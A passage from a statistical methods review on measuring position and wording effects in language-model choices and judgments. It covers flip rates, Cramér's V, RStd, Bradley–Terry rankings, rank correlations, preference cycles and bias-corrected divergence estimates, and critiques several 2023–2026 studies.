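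Ok and colleagues generalize this result to any number of options. They prove that the standard deviation of the shares across positions equals the flip rate times the *positional skew*, which is the same standard deviation computed only among flipped items. With more than two orders, an item counts as flipped if the choice changes in any of them. Different remedies reduce the two factors. In tests on 41 open-weight models, dividing out a model's estimated preference for each letter lowered the skew but hardly changed the flip rate. Combining the probabilities from each order and its reverse removed about a third of the flips and only part of the skew.

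### Counting choices by position

With more than two positions, the direction of a bias is described by the share of choices each position receives, and a test can check whether these shares differ from an even split. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) applied such a test to six open-weight models that graded texts from 1 to 5. The models chose from a list of score descriptions, as in a multiple-choice question. Each list appeared in ten orders, five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and five of the reverse, which put every score in every position twice. A model that gave a text the same score in every order would therefore pick each position exactly 20 percent of the time.

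If O_k is the number of answers at position k, N the total number of answers and n the number of positions, the chi-square statistic is

χ² = Σ (O_k − N/n)² / (N/n)

This statistic grows with the number of answers, so Xu and colleagues also report *Cramér's V*, which does not:

V = √[χ² / (N(n − 1))]

V is 0 if the choices are spread evenly and 1 if they all fall on one position. With two options it equals |2F − 1|, which is 0.25 for the leaning model. The table shows three of the models that graded summaries. The values of V are calculated from the reported chi-square values and the 16,000 answers per model.

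| Model | First position | Last position | χ² | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 639.8 | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 25.2 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 1,691.7 | 0.16 |

The two most biased models lean in opposite directions, so correcting for "first-position bias" requires measuring each model. GPT-OSS-120B also differs statistically significantly from an even split (the threshold is 9.49), but the difference is tiny as measured by V. With 16,000 answers, the test detects differences of about one percentage point.

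Position effects that differ from text to text can cancel out, leaving the overall shares even, and still change which response scores highest. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt by their average score over the ten orders, and again by their average over ten repeats of the usual order. The top response differed between the two rankings on 21 to 38 percent of prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, depending on the data set, and on 15 to 41 percent across all six models. Some of these differences may only be broken ties, because repeats at temperature 0 produce mostly whole-number average scores, and several responses can share the top one.

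### Measures from multiple-choice tests

Researchers also use the correct answers on multiple-choice tests to measure this bias. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models. One of them, llama-30B, answered 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over four letters. It picked A 34.6 percent of the time, B 27.3 percent, C 22.3 percent and D 15.8 percent. On the full test, its accuracy was 53.1 percent. Moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy to 68.2 percent, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2 percent.

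Their measure starts from the *recall* of each letter, which is the share of questions with the correct answer at that letter that the model gets right. The *standard deviation of recalls*, or RStd, is

RStd = √[(1/K) Σ (r_k − r̄)²]

where K is the number of letters, r_k the recall of letter k and r̄ the average recall. For llama-30B, the accuracies with all correct answers moved to A, B, C and D were 68.2, 54.1, 50.1 and 41.2 percent. Used as the four recalls, they give an RStd of 9.7 points.

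Zheng and colleagues preferred the recall for each letter to a count of how often the model picked it, because some letters may be correct more often than others in a test. If most of the correct answers are at C, an accurate model will pick C often without favouring it. RStd still assumes that the correct answers are placed at random. If the questions whose answer is C were harder, the recall for C would be lower even if the model had no bias against C.

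*Choice KL divergence*, or CKLD, from Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, compares totals instead. If p_k is the share of correct answers at letter k and q_k the share of the model's answers there, then

CKLD = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k)

Llama-30B's shares on the 1,000 questions give a CKLD of 0.040 with natural logarithms. CKLD is infinite when a model never picks a letter that is sometimes correct. RStd and CKLD are both still in use, for example in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026). Neither measure shows which letters a model favors, so readers have to check the individual recalls or shares.

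A choice between a lease and a bridge has no correct answer, so recalls and the share of correct answers in each position can't be computed. But if the options are counterbalanced, so that each appears in every position equally often, a model choosing by content alone would pick each of the K positions equally often, and each position's expected share of choices is 1/K. The analyst can then replace p_k with 1/K in CKLD and use the standard deviation of the positions' shares of choices instead of RStd. Ok and colleagues point out that the objection to counts no longer applies, because no position holds more of the attractive options than another. With two options, this standard deviation equals the RStd an analyst would get by arbitrarily naming one option in each item "correct" and computing over both orders.

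*Look at the Text* (2024) uses another method that needs no correct answers. It shuffles the options several times and computes the entropy of the model's answers. This again measures how much the choices vary, but not which position or label the model favors.

### Separating position from label

In a list labelled A, B, C and D, the first option is always A, so a preference for the first position and a preference for the letter A produce the same counts. To separate these preferences, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in one test, so that "B" could appear anywhere in the list, and in another removed the letters and had the model give the option itself.

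For GPT-3.5-turbo, RStd on the MMLU knowledge test was 5.5 points with ordinary letters and 5.1 with shuffled letters, but 1.0 without letters. Its bias was therefore mostly toward letters. Other models, including llama-30B, remained clearly biased without letters, and the bias of two Llama 2 versions grew slightly on some tests. Removing the letters also changes the response format, so the missing letters may not explain the whole drop.

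A study of preferences can avoid this ambiguity by assigning labels independently of position. Researchers can then count the same answers by position and by label, and a bias toward a position averages out of the counts by label, and vice versa.

### Two models of reversal

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) use the flip rate to look for position bias. They had four open-weight models judge pairs of responses to 194 prompts, each pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. They set out two simple models of a judge to interpret the reversals.

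In the *content-noise* model, the judge has a stable preference for one response and picks it with probability p, independently in each order. Its verdict reverses if it picks the preferred response in one order and the other response in the other order:

R = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This peaks at one half, when p = 0.5. No flip rate that comes from randomness alone can exceed one half, even if p differs between items.

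In the *position-following* model, the judge ignores content and picks the first response with probability q. The verdict reverses if the judge picks the same position both times:

R = q² + (1 − q)²

The reversal rate is lowest at q = 0.5, where it equals one half, and rises to 1 when the judge always picks the same position. The formula gives the same result for q and 1 − q, so you can't tell from the reversal rate which position the judge prefers.

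| Judge | Pairs reversed | p, if only content noise | q, if only position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 78.8% | impossible | 0.88 |
| Yi 1.5 | 53.4% | impossible | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.3% | 0.62 | impossible |
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.1% | 0.70 | impossible |

Real judges can respond to both content and position, and the 50 percent line has a simple meaning for them too. Let m be the probability of X averaged over both orders, and d = p₁ − p₂ the position effect. If the two draws are independent, the reversal rate is

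R = ½ + ½ [d² − (2m − 1)²]

The margin by which the judge prefers X to Y, averaged over the orders, is 2m − 1. The rate exceeds one half only if the position effect is larger than this margin. For the leaning model, the position effect is 0.25 and the margin is 0.65, so the rate is 0.32. Over many items, a rate above one half means the squared position effects are larger, on average, than the squared margins.

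Gemma's rate is therefore good evidence that position outweighed content in its judgments. A model can have a position bias and still reverse less than 50 percent of the time, like the leaning model, so Awuni and colleagues say that the reversal rates of Llama and Qwen cannot distinguish noise from a milder position bias. The 50 percent line is also less useful for judges run at temperature 0, because nearly any reversal there is a presentation effect, whatever the overall rate.

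The direction of the reversals can show whether judges favour one position, which the reversal rate alone cannot. Across the four judges, the verdict reversed in 55.4 percent of pairs, and 77.8 percent of all single verdicts went to the response shown first. If every reversal had favoured the first response, that share would be 0.5 + 0.554/2, or 77.7 percent. Nearly all of the reversals must therefore have favoured the first response, although the calculation is approximate because about 3 percent of verdicts were ties.

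Position bias probably explains most of Llama's and Qwen's reversals too, even though both rates are below the line. Noise would have sent about half of the reversals in each direction. If these two models had only been noisy, the share of first choices across the panel would have been at most about 67 percent, but it was higher.

The same calculation casts doubt on the estimate for Yi. If nearly all of its reversals favoured the first response, Yi picked the first response about 77 percent of the time, not 63 percent. It probably judged some pairs by content and others by position, instead of picking the first response with the same probability for every pair.

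### A position effect in 29 questions

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a significant first-position bias from a much smaller sample. Two OpenAI models compared two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. "Response A" won the majority of trials on 21 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge (p = 0.024) and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini (p = 0.458).

Majorities on 21 of 29 questions are consistent with a true share anywhere from about 54 to 85 percent. The paper presents the difference between the judges as important, but the difference is only four questions and could easily be due to chance. Counting majorities also gives a narrow win the same weight as a unanimous one.

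It is also unclear whether the result concerns position. The paper defines A as the response shown first and states that the order varied at random between trials, but its limitations section identifies A as the response GPT-4o-mini wrote. If A meant the first position, a judge that consistently preferred one response would have answered A in only about half of the trials. But GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. If those verdicts referred to position, the judges would have had to ignore the content of the responses completely on these questions.

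More plausibly, A stood for GPT-4o-mini's response wherever it appeared. The 21 majorities would then measure how often the judge preferred that response, and the random order would have averaged out most of any position effect. Yagubyan acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini's result could partly reflect a preference for its own writing. To measure position bias, a study has to record both which response won and where it appeared.

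### What counterbalancing removes

Telling a model to ignore the order of the options does little to reduce the bias. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were shuffled and that it should consider them fairly, its RStd on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points. Xu and colleagues found that a similar instruction reduced their estimate of position bias by about 1 percent. Showing every option in every position and averaging the results is more reliable. This takes only as many orders as there are options, because rotating a list of four puts each option in each position once.

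Averaging removes the advantage an option gets from its position, but the result isn't always the preference the model would have without position bias. Zheng and colleagues treat a letter preference as a factor that multiplies the probability of whichever option has that letter. Suppose position works this way in the leaning model, which chooses X with probability 0.95 when X is first (odds of 19 to 1) and 0.70 when X is second (odds of 7 to 3). The geometric mean of these odds, which cancels the factor, is about 6.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.87. The plain average of the two probabilities is 0.825. Averaging still correctly shows which option the model favours, but it can understate how strongly.

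Counterbalancing also hides the difference between a model without a preference and a model that didn't use its preference:

| Model | Average probability of X | Share of first-position choices |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Near-tied | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Position follower | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Leaning | 0.825 | 0.625 |

After averaging, three of the four models look indifferent. The position follower's average of 0.50 doesn't show whether it has no preference between X and Y or has one that would appear in another format. Reporting the share of first-position choices next to the average at least shows readers when a model is following position, and it requires no additional answers.

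Awuni and colleagues mainly tested whether judges favour responses from their own model family, and counterbalancing weakened that signal. When a verdict reversed after the responses swapped positions, they gave each response half a point. This stops a judge that follows position from appearing to favour any family, but it also discards any real preference in the reversed pairs. Under this rule, judges' support for their own families was on average 6.7 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than their support for other families.

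Keeping only pairs with the same winner in both orders raised the difference to 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues warn that this is not a corrected estimate, because the filter selects pairs by their outcome. The filter also changes the mix of judges. Qwen gave consistent verdicts on 58 percent of its pairs and Gemma on only 21 percent, so Qwen has nearly three times as much influence as Gemma on the filtered result.

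Discarding inconsistent pairs exaggerates preferences even when order has no effect. Suppose a model picks X with probability 0.70 in both orders. It picks X twice in 49 percent of pairs and Y twice in 9 percent. Among the consistent pairs, X wins 49 out of 58 times, so a 70 percent preference looks like 84 percent. The leaning model's average similarly rises from 0.825 to 0.98. A position follower has no consistent pairs, so it drops out of the data, and the remaining models look less biased as a group than the full set tested.

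Finally, counterbalancing only removes effects of the order that the experimenter varies. When Xu and colleagues had models grade a text on several criteria in one prompt, moving a criterion to a different place in the list also shifted its average score, by up to 0.8 points on the five-point scale. Balancing the order of the scores would not have corrected this.

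## Stability of whole rankings

Studies with many options often combine a model's pairwise choices into one ranking, then check whether the ranking changes when the wording or order does. This requires a method for inferring a ranking from pairwise choices and a method for comparing two rankings. Both methods pool many choices, so a ranking can stay almost the same while many of the choices behind it change.

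### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option i a positive strength π_i and assumes that the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the ratio of their strengths. If the bridge task is three times as strong as the lease, a model should pick the bridge 75 percent of the time. If the lease is three times as strong as a third task, the bridge is nine times as strong as that task and should beat it 90 percent of the time, even if the study never offered that pair. A study can therefore rank 200 options, which form 19,900 pairs, from a few thousand choices. Researchers often treat the logarithm of an option's strength as its utility, so that the probability depends only on the difference between the two utilities.

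Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, used this method to rank 200 films. Eight models answered "A" or "B" to 4,000 pairs per run, in five runs, with a random order for each pair. The fitting procedure looks for strengths at which every film's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In each round it divides a film's wins by

Σ n_ij / (π_i + π_j), over all opponents j

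where n_ij is the number of times the two films met, and it repeats this until the strengths stop changing. A film that won every comparison would end up with infinite strength, so Jee and Shaw added a small constant to the win totals.

A fitted probability of 0.60 between two films mostly reflects how the two films did against all their other opponents. It doesn't mean that the model picks the first film 60 percent of the time. Jee and Shaw set the temperature to 0, and when they repeated a comparison ten times, the models gave their majority answer between 95.9 and 100 percent of the time.

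Pooling choices from both orders also hides position bias, as averaging does for a single pair. If the bias is the same for every film, the fitted strengths move closer together but their ranking stays the same.

### Comparing two rankings

*Spearman's rank correlation* starts from the difference d between an option's ranks in the two lists. With n options and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n (n² − 1)]

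*Kendall's rank correlation* counts pairs instead. If C pairs stand in the same order in both rankings and D pairs stand in opposite orders,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ are both 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four options form six pairs. If two neighbours swap, one pair changes order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 and ρ is 0.80. If the first and last options swap, five pairs change order, so τ is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67.

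Kendall's correlation, τ, is a rescaled flip rate, because the share of pairs that change order is (1 − τ)/2. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) uses this share, averaged over ten random orders of the same list, as its index of order dependence.

Rank correlations can stay high even when many close options change order, because most pairs in a long list are far apart and easy to order. Suppose two prompts rank 200 films, and the second ranking reverses the order within each block of ten (ranks 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and so on). Of the 199 pairs of neighbours, 180 change order. But Kendall's τ is still 0.91 and Spearman's ρ is 0.995, because films in different blocks keep their relative order. Many close options could also have changed order in Mazeika and colleagues' results, despite the near-perfect correlation between utilities at different temperatures.

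Whether a change in ranking matters depends on how the ranking is used. Frohmann and colleagues studied models that score search results, where a threshold decides which documents to keep. Five trained scorers were almost equal on a standard measure of ranking quality, but after the same documents were reshuffled, the set each scorer kept overlapped with its earlier set by only 0.66 to 0.84. A document just above the threshold can drop out after a slight change in its score. They also warn that their rank-based index may rank scorers differently from a count of changed decisions, so it's better to measure the decisions as well.

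### Film preferences under four wordings

Jee and Shaw used Spearman's correlation to test how much wording changed the film rankings of the larger model from each of four companies. They asked each model, in separate questions, which film it preferred, which it liked more and which was closer to its taste. The average correlation among the three rankings ranged from 0.843 to 0.884 across the models, above the threshold of 0.80 they had set in advance. If the fitted scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.85 means that about one pair of films in six changes order.

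The rankings from the five runs with identical wording agreed no better than those from the three different wordings. Their average correlation ranged from 0.831 to 0.925 across the eight models. Each run drew its own pairs and covered at most a fifth of the possible ones, so two rankings would differ even if every choice were fixed. The three wordings may therefore have had little or no effect on the rankings. A model-by-model comparison would settle whether they did.

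The fourth wording was "You are recommending a film to a general audience. Which would you recommend?" Its rankings correlated with those from the other wordings at only about 0.26 to 0.31, so under the same assumption, roughly two pairs in five change order.

Wording that names an audience changes what counts as a good answer, so it creates a separate item, not another presentation of the same one. A person can love a slow Bengali drama and recommend a cartoon to a room full of strangers without being inconsistent. Jee and Shaw treated the two wordings as a contrast from the start and expected the results to diverge. It is important to decide this in advance, because otherwise an analyst can attribute any low correlation to a different question and count any high one as a successful replication.

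Jee and Shaw take the low correlation as confirmation that the models distinguish their own evaluation from suitability for an audience. This is plausible, but the correlation alone can't establish it. Each model produced only one ranking under the recommendation wording, so the reproducibility of that ranking is unknown. If it were as reproducible as the least reproducible of the other rankings, correcting for noise would raise the correlation only from 0.31 to about 0.37. But erratic answers to the recommendation question would also produce a low correlation. Better evidence would be that films with broad appeal moved up under that wording.

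The study mainly found that critically acclaimed but obscure films beat commercial hits without critical recognition, winning 65.6 to 87.8 percent of comparisons. A ranking in which neighbouring films swapped places would still show this. The ranking's stability is much weaker support for claims about how films with both acclaim and commercial success compare with films that had only acclaim. The films with both won between 41.2 and 60.8 percent of these comparisons, which also produced most of the answers that varied on repetition.

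### Fifty wordings and the preferences they switch on

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* looks at what drives the choices instead of comparing whole rankings. Small, fast models chose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. A language model produced 50 wordings of the question by paraphrasing "Which of these two names do you prefer?", and each wording was used with 200 pairs in both orders. For a feature such as numerical size, the study computed how often the models chose the option with more of it.

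Some preferences were strong when averaged over wordings. The models chose the larger number in 70 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model, and chose names popular among babies born in 2020 in 65 to 75 percent. But the strength of several preferences, and sometimes their direction, changed with the wording. The models tended to favour the first option more when given a command ("Please indicate...") than when asked an ordinary question.

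The study also split the variance in win rates into a part due to wording, a part due to the pair, and noise. Wording accounted for from 1.3 percent of the variance (Gemini 3 Flash on cities) to 19.5 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5 on numbers). In 12 of the 14 combinations of model and domain, win rates varied significantly more between wordings than sampling noise would produce. The share due to wording is hard to interpret alone because it falls when the answers get noisier. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on numbers, the wording variance of 0.010 corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so two typical wordings could easily give win rates of 60 and 75 percent.

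Here too, some of the variation arises because the paraphrases change the question. The clearest outlier asked which option the model would "put first", and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly chose the one that came first in alphabetical or numerical order. Other paraphrases asked which option had greater intrinsic value or seemed more fitting, which is reasonable for a baby name but less obviously so for the number 412. But "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" was also an occasional outlier, and it is hard to see how that wording changes the question. Removing the doubtful wordings and recomputing the variance would show how much of the effect they cause.

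### Pairwise preference instability

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, tested three open-weight models that rank a whole list of film or book recommendations at once. They showed the models each list in 20 random orders. They read the rankings from token probabilities, so the plain models would always return the same ranking for the same input.

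Their main measure, *pairwise preference instability*, or PPI, divides the list into position groups, such as head, middle and tail. For two options i and j, let q(i, j | b) be the share of rankings that put i above j when the two started in a particular combination b of groups, for example i in the head and j in the tail. Then

PPI(i, j) = max q(i, j | b) − min q(i, j | b)

The maximum and minimum cover every combination that occurred at least once, and the final score is the average over all pairs of options. This score is 0 if position never matters and 1 if, for every pair, some combination always favours i and another always favours j.

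A companion measure, *global preference inconsistency* (GPI), is the average share of the 20 rankings that contradict, on a pair, the single ranking that best fits them all. A second, *listwise output consistency*, is the average Kendall correlation between the rankings. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B on lists of 25 films, first without correction and then with three methods meant to reduce position bias. The hit rate measures how often a film the user went on to watch reached the top five.

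| Method | Hit rate | PPI | GPI | Kendall | PPI from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.556 | 0.478 | 0.115 | 0.636 | up to 0.50 |
| Merge three shuffled rankings | 0.548 | 0.299 | 0.083 | 0.748 | up to 0.42 |
| Pick the best, remove it, reshuffle | 0.563 | 0.197 | 0.059 | 0.827 | up to 0.35 |
| Correct for measured position bias | 0.592 | 0.833 | 0.365 | 0.118 | up to 0.86 |

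The last method, an adaptation of a system called STELLA, has the best hit rate and by far the least stable rankings. It also gave every input position a nearly equal chance of reaching the top five, so checking only for average position bias would have made it look successful. Bito and colleagues found that the methods ranked in the same order on all three stability measures, for every model and both data sets. STELLA updates its estimates using only the model's top choice in each round, so the order further down the list may be close to arbitrary.

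The last column of the table, which isn't from the study, shows why a PPI score needs a baseline. Three position groups make nine combinations, so a pair appears in each combination only about twice in 20 orders. With two observations, the share q can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the largest and smallest of the nine shares will usually be far apart, whatever the model does.

Suppose i beats j in 90 percent of orders, regardless of which groups the two are in, and each combination of groups has exactly two orders. The maximum is almost certain to be 1. But the chance that i wins both orders in all nine combinations is only 0.9^18, or 15 percent, so the minimum is usually 0.5 or lower. The expected score is 0.47, compared with 0.31 if i wins 95 percent of orders and 0.92 if the two are evenly matched, even though the position groups have no effect in any of these cases.

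The values in the table come from the same calculation, assuming every pair is as consistent as the method's GPI implies. Real pairs differ in consistency, which lowers the baseline, so these values are upper limits. Some of the measured instability is probably real, since the uncorrected model clearly favoured later positions. But chance alone could put the four methods in the same order, and a PPI of 0.478 can't by itself show that the position groups matter. Shuffling the group labels among the 20 orders and recomputing the score would give a proper baseline.

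The agreement among the three measures is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because GPI and the average Kendall correlation both depend only on how often each option beats each other option across the 20 orders, and PPI splits up the same results by position. The three correction methods do their own random shuffling, so their rankings could change even when the input order stays the same, unless the shuffles are fixed in advance.

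GPI also doesn't isolate what its name suggests. If every pair has a 90 percent winner and all the winners fit one ranking perfectly, GPI is still 0.10. No ranking can bring GPI below the less frequent outcome's share, averaged across pairs. Only the part of GPI above that minimum reflects contradictions among the majority choices.

### Cycles

Majority choices contradict each other when they form a *cycle*, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Choices without cycles are *transitive*. A model can have cycles without presentation effects, or presentation effects without cycles. For example, the position follower always chooses the option shown first. If A is always shown before B, and B before C, it chooses A over B, B over C, and A over C. These choices are transitive, but they all reverse when the order of each pair is reversed. A model that always chose rock over scissors,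 scissors over paper, and paper over rock would have perfect agreement between orders, but its choices would form a cycle and so couldn't be used to rank the options.

Zhao and colleagues measured order stability and transitivity separately on four-option knowledge questions. Depending on the model, 67 to 83 percent of pairwise choices stayed the same when the options were swapped, compared with 50 percent for random answers. Transitivity, measured with the order held fixed, was 89 to 97 percent, compared with 59 percent for random answers. These models are from 2024, but the gap between the two scores fits the example of the position follower. High transitivity within one order is therefore weak evidence of stability across orders.

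A count of cycles that pools both orders of each pair mixes cycles with choices that flip when the order is reversed. *Bouba Beats Kiki* includes such a count for an earlier data set, measured as the smallest share of choices that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking. For names, this share was between 10 and 28 percent for all but one of the wordings. Because each pair appeared in both orders, a single flip puts two choices in conflict, and a model that always chose the option in the same position would score 50 percent without a cycle in either order. For numbers, the wording that asked which number to put first scored only 0.2 percent, probably because it turned a matter of taste into a sorting task.

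Chance also produces cycles, in a quarter of triples if every choice is a coin toss. In the film study, between 3.8 and 12.7 percent of the triples formed cycles. Choices drawn at random from the fitted Bradley–Terry models would have produced 16 to 20 percent, so there was no sign of cycles beyond noise. The observed rates were probably lower because Bradley–Terry treats a close pair as nearly a coin toss, while a language model at temperature 0 gives almost the same answer every time.

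### A test against every single ranking

Chawla and colleagues looked for cycles that noise can't explain. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from lists of 50 items, in four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which American city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life.

Their test uses a stricter form of transitivity. If a language model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Bradley–Terry implies this. In the tasks above, for example, two probabilities of 0.75 led to one of 0.90. The same holds for any statistical model that gives each option one fixed score and adds independent noise of the same kind to every comparison. The test statistic is the average amount by which the probability of choosing A over C falls below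 the larger of the other two probabilities.

Sampling noise produces some shortfall even if a single ranking is correct. To estimate how much, the team ordered the items by average win rate and fitted the best curve for predicting choice probability from the gap in win rate between two items. The only constraint was that the curve never fall. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from that curve. In nearly every case, the observed shortfall was too large to be explained by the noise in the simulations. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to have the car hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

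The result also bears on *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model. This model is closely related to Bradley–Terry and gives each outcome one score plus normally distributed noise. Chawla and colleagues cite it as a leading example of the assumption that their test rejects, but they tested that assumption on jokes, traffic dilemmas and facts, not on the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. Their result shows that a single scale can fail to describe a model's choices. A high correlation between two fitted scales wouldn't reveal this failure, because both fits would average over the same cycles.

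To rule out presentation as the cause, the team repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of four wordings and two orders. The shortfall exceeded the simulated level in all eight for every model and task. The median shortfall ranged from a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the traffic dilemmas.

However, holding the order fixed has an unexpected side effect. In one condition, the item that came earlier in the researchers' list was always shown first, and in the other it was always shown second. Suppose a model has a single scale on which X has a utility of 0, Y of 0.75 and Z of 1.5, and showing an option first adds 1 to its utility.

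| Choice | Earlier letter first | Later letter first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Y over Z | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Z over X | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With the earlier letter first, the model chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. A single ranking combined with an ordinary position bias produces this cycle. With the later letter first, and in the average of the two orders, the choices follow the ranking Z, Y, X. The fixed-order test therefore can't rule out position bias as the cause of a cycle. The main test can, at least for a bias that is the same for every item, because it pools both orders. But it also pools the four wordings, and if these have different rankings, pooling them could produce a cycle. Averaging the two orders within a single wording would address both explanations.

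### Mixtures of orderings

Chawla and colleagues suggest that the cycles come from a mix of several rankings, each consistent. Majority votes can produce cycles in the same way. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

Their mixture model assumes that, for each choice, the language model first picks ordering k with probability w_k. With probability α_k it then tosses a coin, and otherwise it chooses by that ordering's Bradley–Terry probabilities P_k:

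P(i over j) = Σ w_k [α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) P_k(i over j)], over all orderings k

The fit allows up to five orderings. Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights as an effective number of orderings, the exponential of the weights' entropy. This number is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. It ranged from 1.00 in several cases to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the traffic dilemmas. Values close to 5 are best read as "many", because the method was less accurate with five orderings than with fewer in tests on simulated data.

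The best evidence for the mixture is its predictive accuracy. Chawla and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the mixture and a single ranking to the rest, and predicted the missing choices. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as the single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and traffic dilemmas. They attribute the small gains on jokes and cities to the language models having nearly a single ordering there, but their own estimates don't fit this explanation well. The effective number is above 1.5 for five of the seven models on jokes and above 2 for four of the seven on cities.

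In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture puts practically all the weight on one ordering, yet the shortfall test rejects a single ordering. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, for example, has an effective number of 1.00 and one of the largest shortfalls, 0.077. The method finds no mixture that explains the cycles in these cases. Chawla and colleagues mention two other possible explanations from the study of human choice. A chooser may compare options on several dimensions at once, or the noise in different comparisons may be correlated, which can't be distinguished from multiple orderings in their model.

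An ordering in the mixture doesn't necessarily represent a set of values. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations took about three orderings, even though that question has a right answer. Two of them ranked Denver third of the 50 cities, and the dominant one ranked it 41st. The team calls this structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items. This result doesn't settle whether several orderings could amount to preferences on questions of taste or morality.

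The mixture also can't show whether the orderings come from the presentation, because the fit uses the total wins for each pair across all four wordings and both orders. Half of the joke prompts told the model that it was a comedian and half did not. If the model ranked the jokes differently with and without that role, the totals would look just like those of a model that switches between two rankings at random under an unchanged prompt. Fitting one set of orderings with weights that can differ by wording would distinguish this presentation effect from choice randomness, because the weights would shift with the role only in the first case.

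## Estimating the measures from limited data

The four imaginary models have known probabilities, but an experimenter who samples answers from a real model observes only frequencies, which vary by chance. If the experimenter draws 20 answers per order from the indifferent model, the share of X will usually differ a little between the orders. The total variation distance between the two samples averages 0.125, more than the near-tied model's true distance of 0.10. A sampled divergence therefore needs a correction or a test before it can count as evidence of a presentation effect.

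### Why sampled divergences are too high

A divergence can't be negative, so when the true value is zero, chance differences can only raise the estimate. The entropy form of Jensen–Shannon divergence shows how large this increase is. Two draws from the indifferent model match half the time, giving a sampled entropy of 0 bits, and differ half the time, giving 1 bit. The sampled entropy averages 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that entropy calculated from sampled frequencies is never too high on average, whatever the distribution.

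With m draws and K options, the shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2m ln 2) bits. In the divergence, the pooled entropy uses all the draws, so its shortfall is small, but each separate entropy uses only the draws from one presentation and falls short by more. The difference between them is therefore too high, by about

(presentations − 1)(options − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where N is the total number of draws. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the same expression for mutual information, in natural logarithms. In Bâ's example, which relates drivers' ages to their insurance claims, a sample of 100 overstates the information by 0.03, about three times its true value.

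For six presentations and two options, the formula gives 0.06 bits at ten draws per presentation and 0.12 bits at five. The table compares these figures with the exact average divergence for a model whose choice distribution is the same under all six presentations, so the true value is always 0.

| Probability of X | Five draws each | Ten draws each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.143 | 0.064 |
| 0.95 | 0.090 | 0.061 |
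| 0.99 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| Formula | 0.120 | 0.060 |

In their MoralChoice survey, Scherrer and colleagues took five draws per question form for clear scenarios and ten for ambiguous ones, and put the sampled frequencies directly into their formulas. A model that chose at random under every form has a true question-form consistency of 1, but its estimate would average 0.94 with ten draws and 0.86 with five. The threshold for consistency was 0.6, so this bias alone would rarely make a model fail, but with five draws it accounts for about a third of the divergence the threshold allows.

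The bias also affects comparisons, because it penalises uncertain models more than decisive ones and gives the same model different scores on two sets of scenarios if the number of draws differs. Most models were nearly certain on the clear scenarios, so the bias there was well below the worst case.

### Correcting the bias

The simplest correction subtracts the formula's value from the sampled divergence. Bâ recommends this for samples of up to 200 and finds that it makes little difference at 500 or more. Some corrected values will be negative, because the correction centres the estimates on the true value. Replacing the negative values with zero before averaging over items puts part of the bias back.

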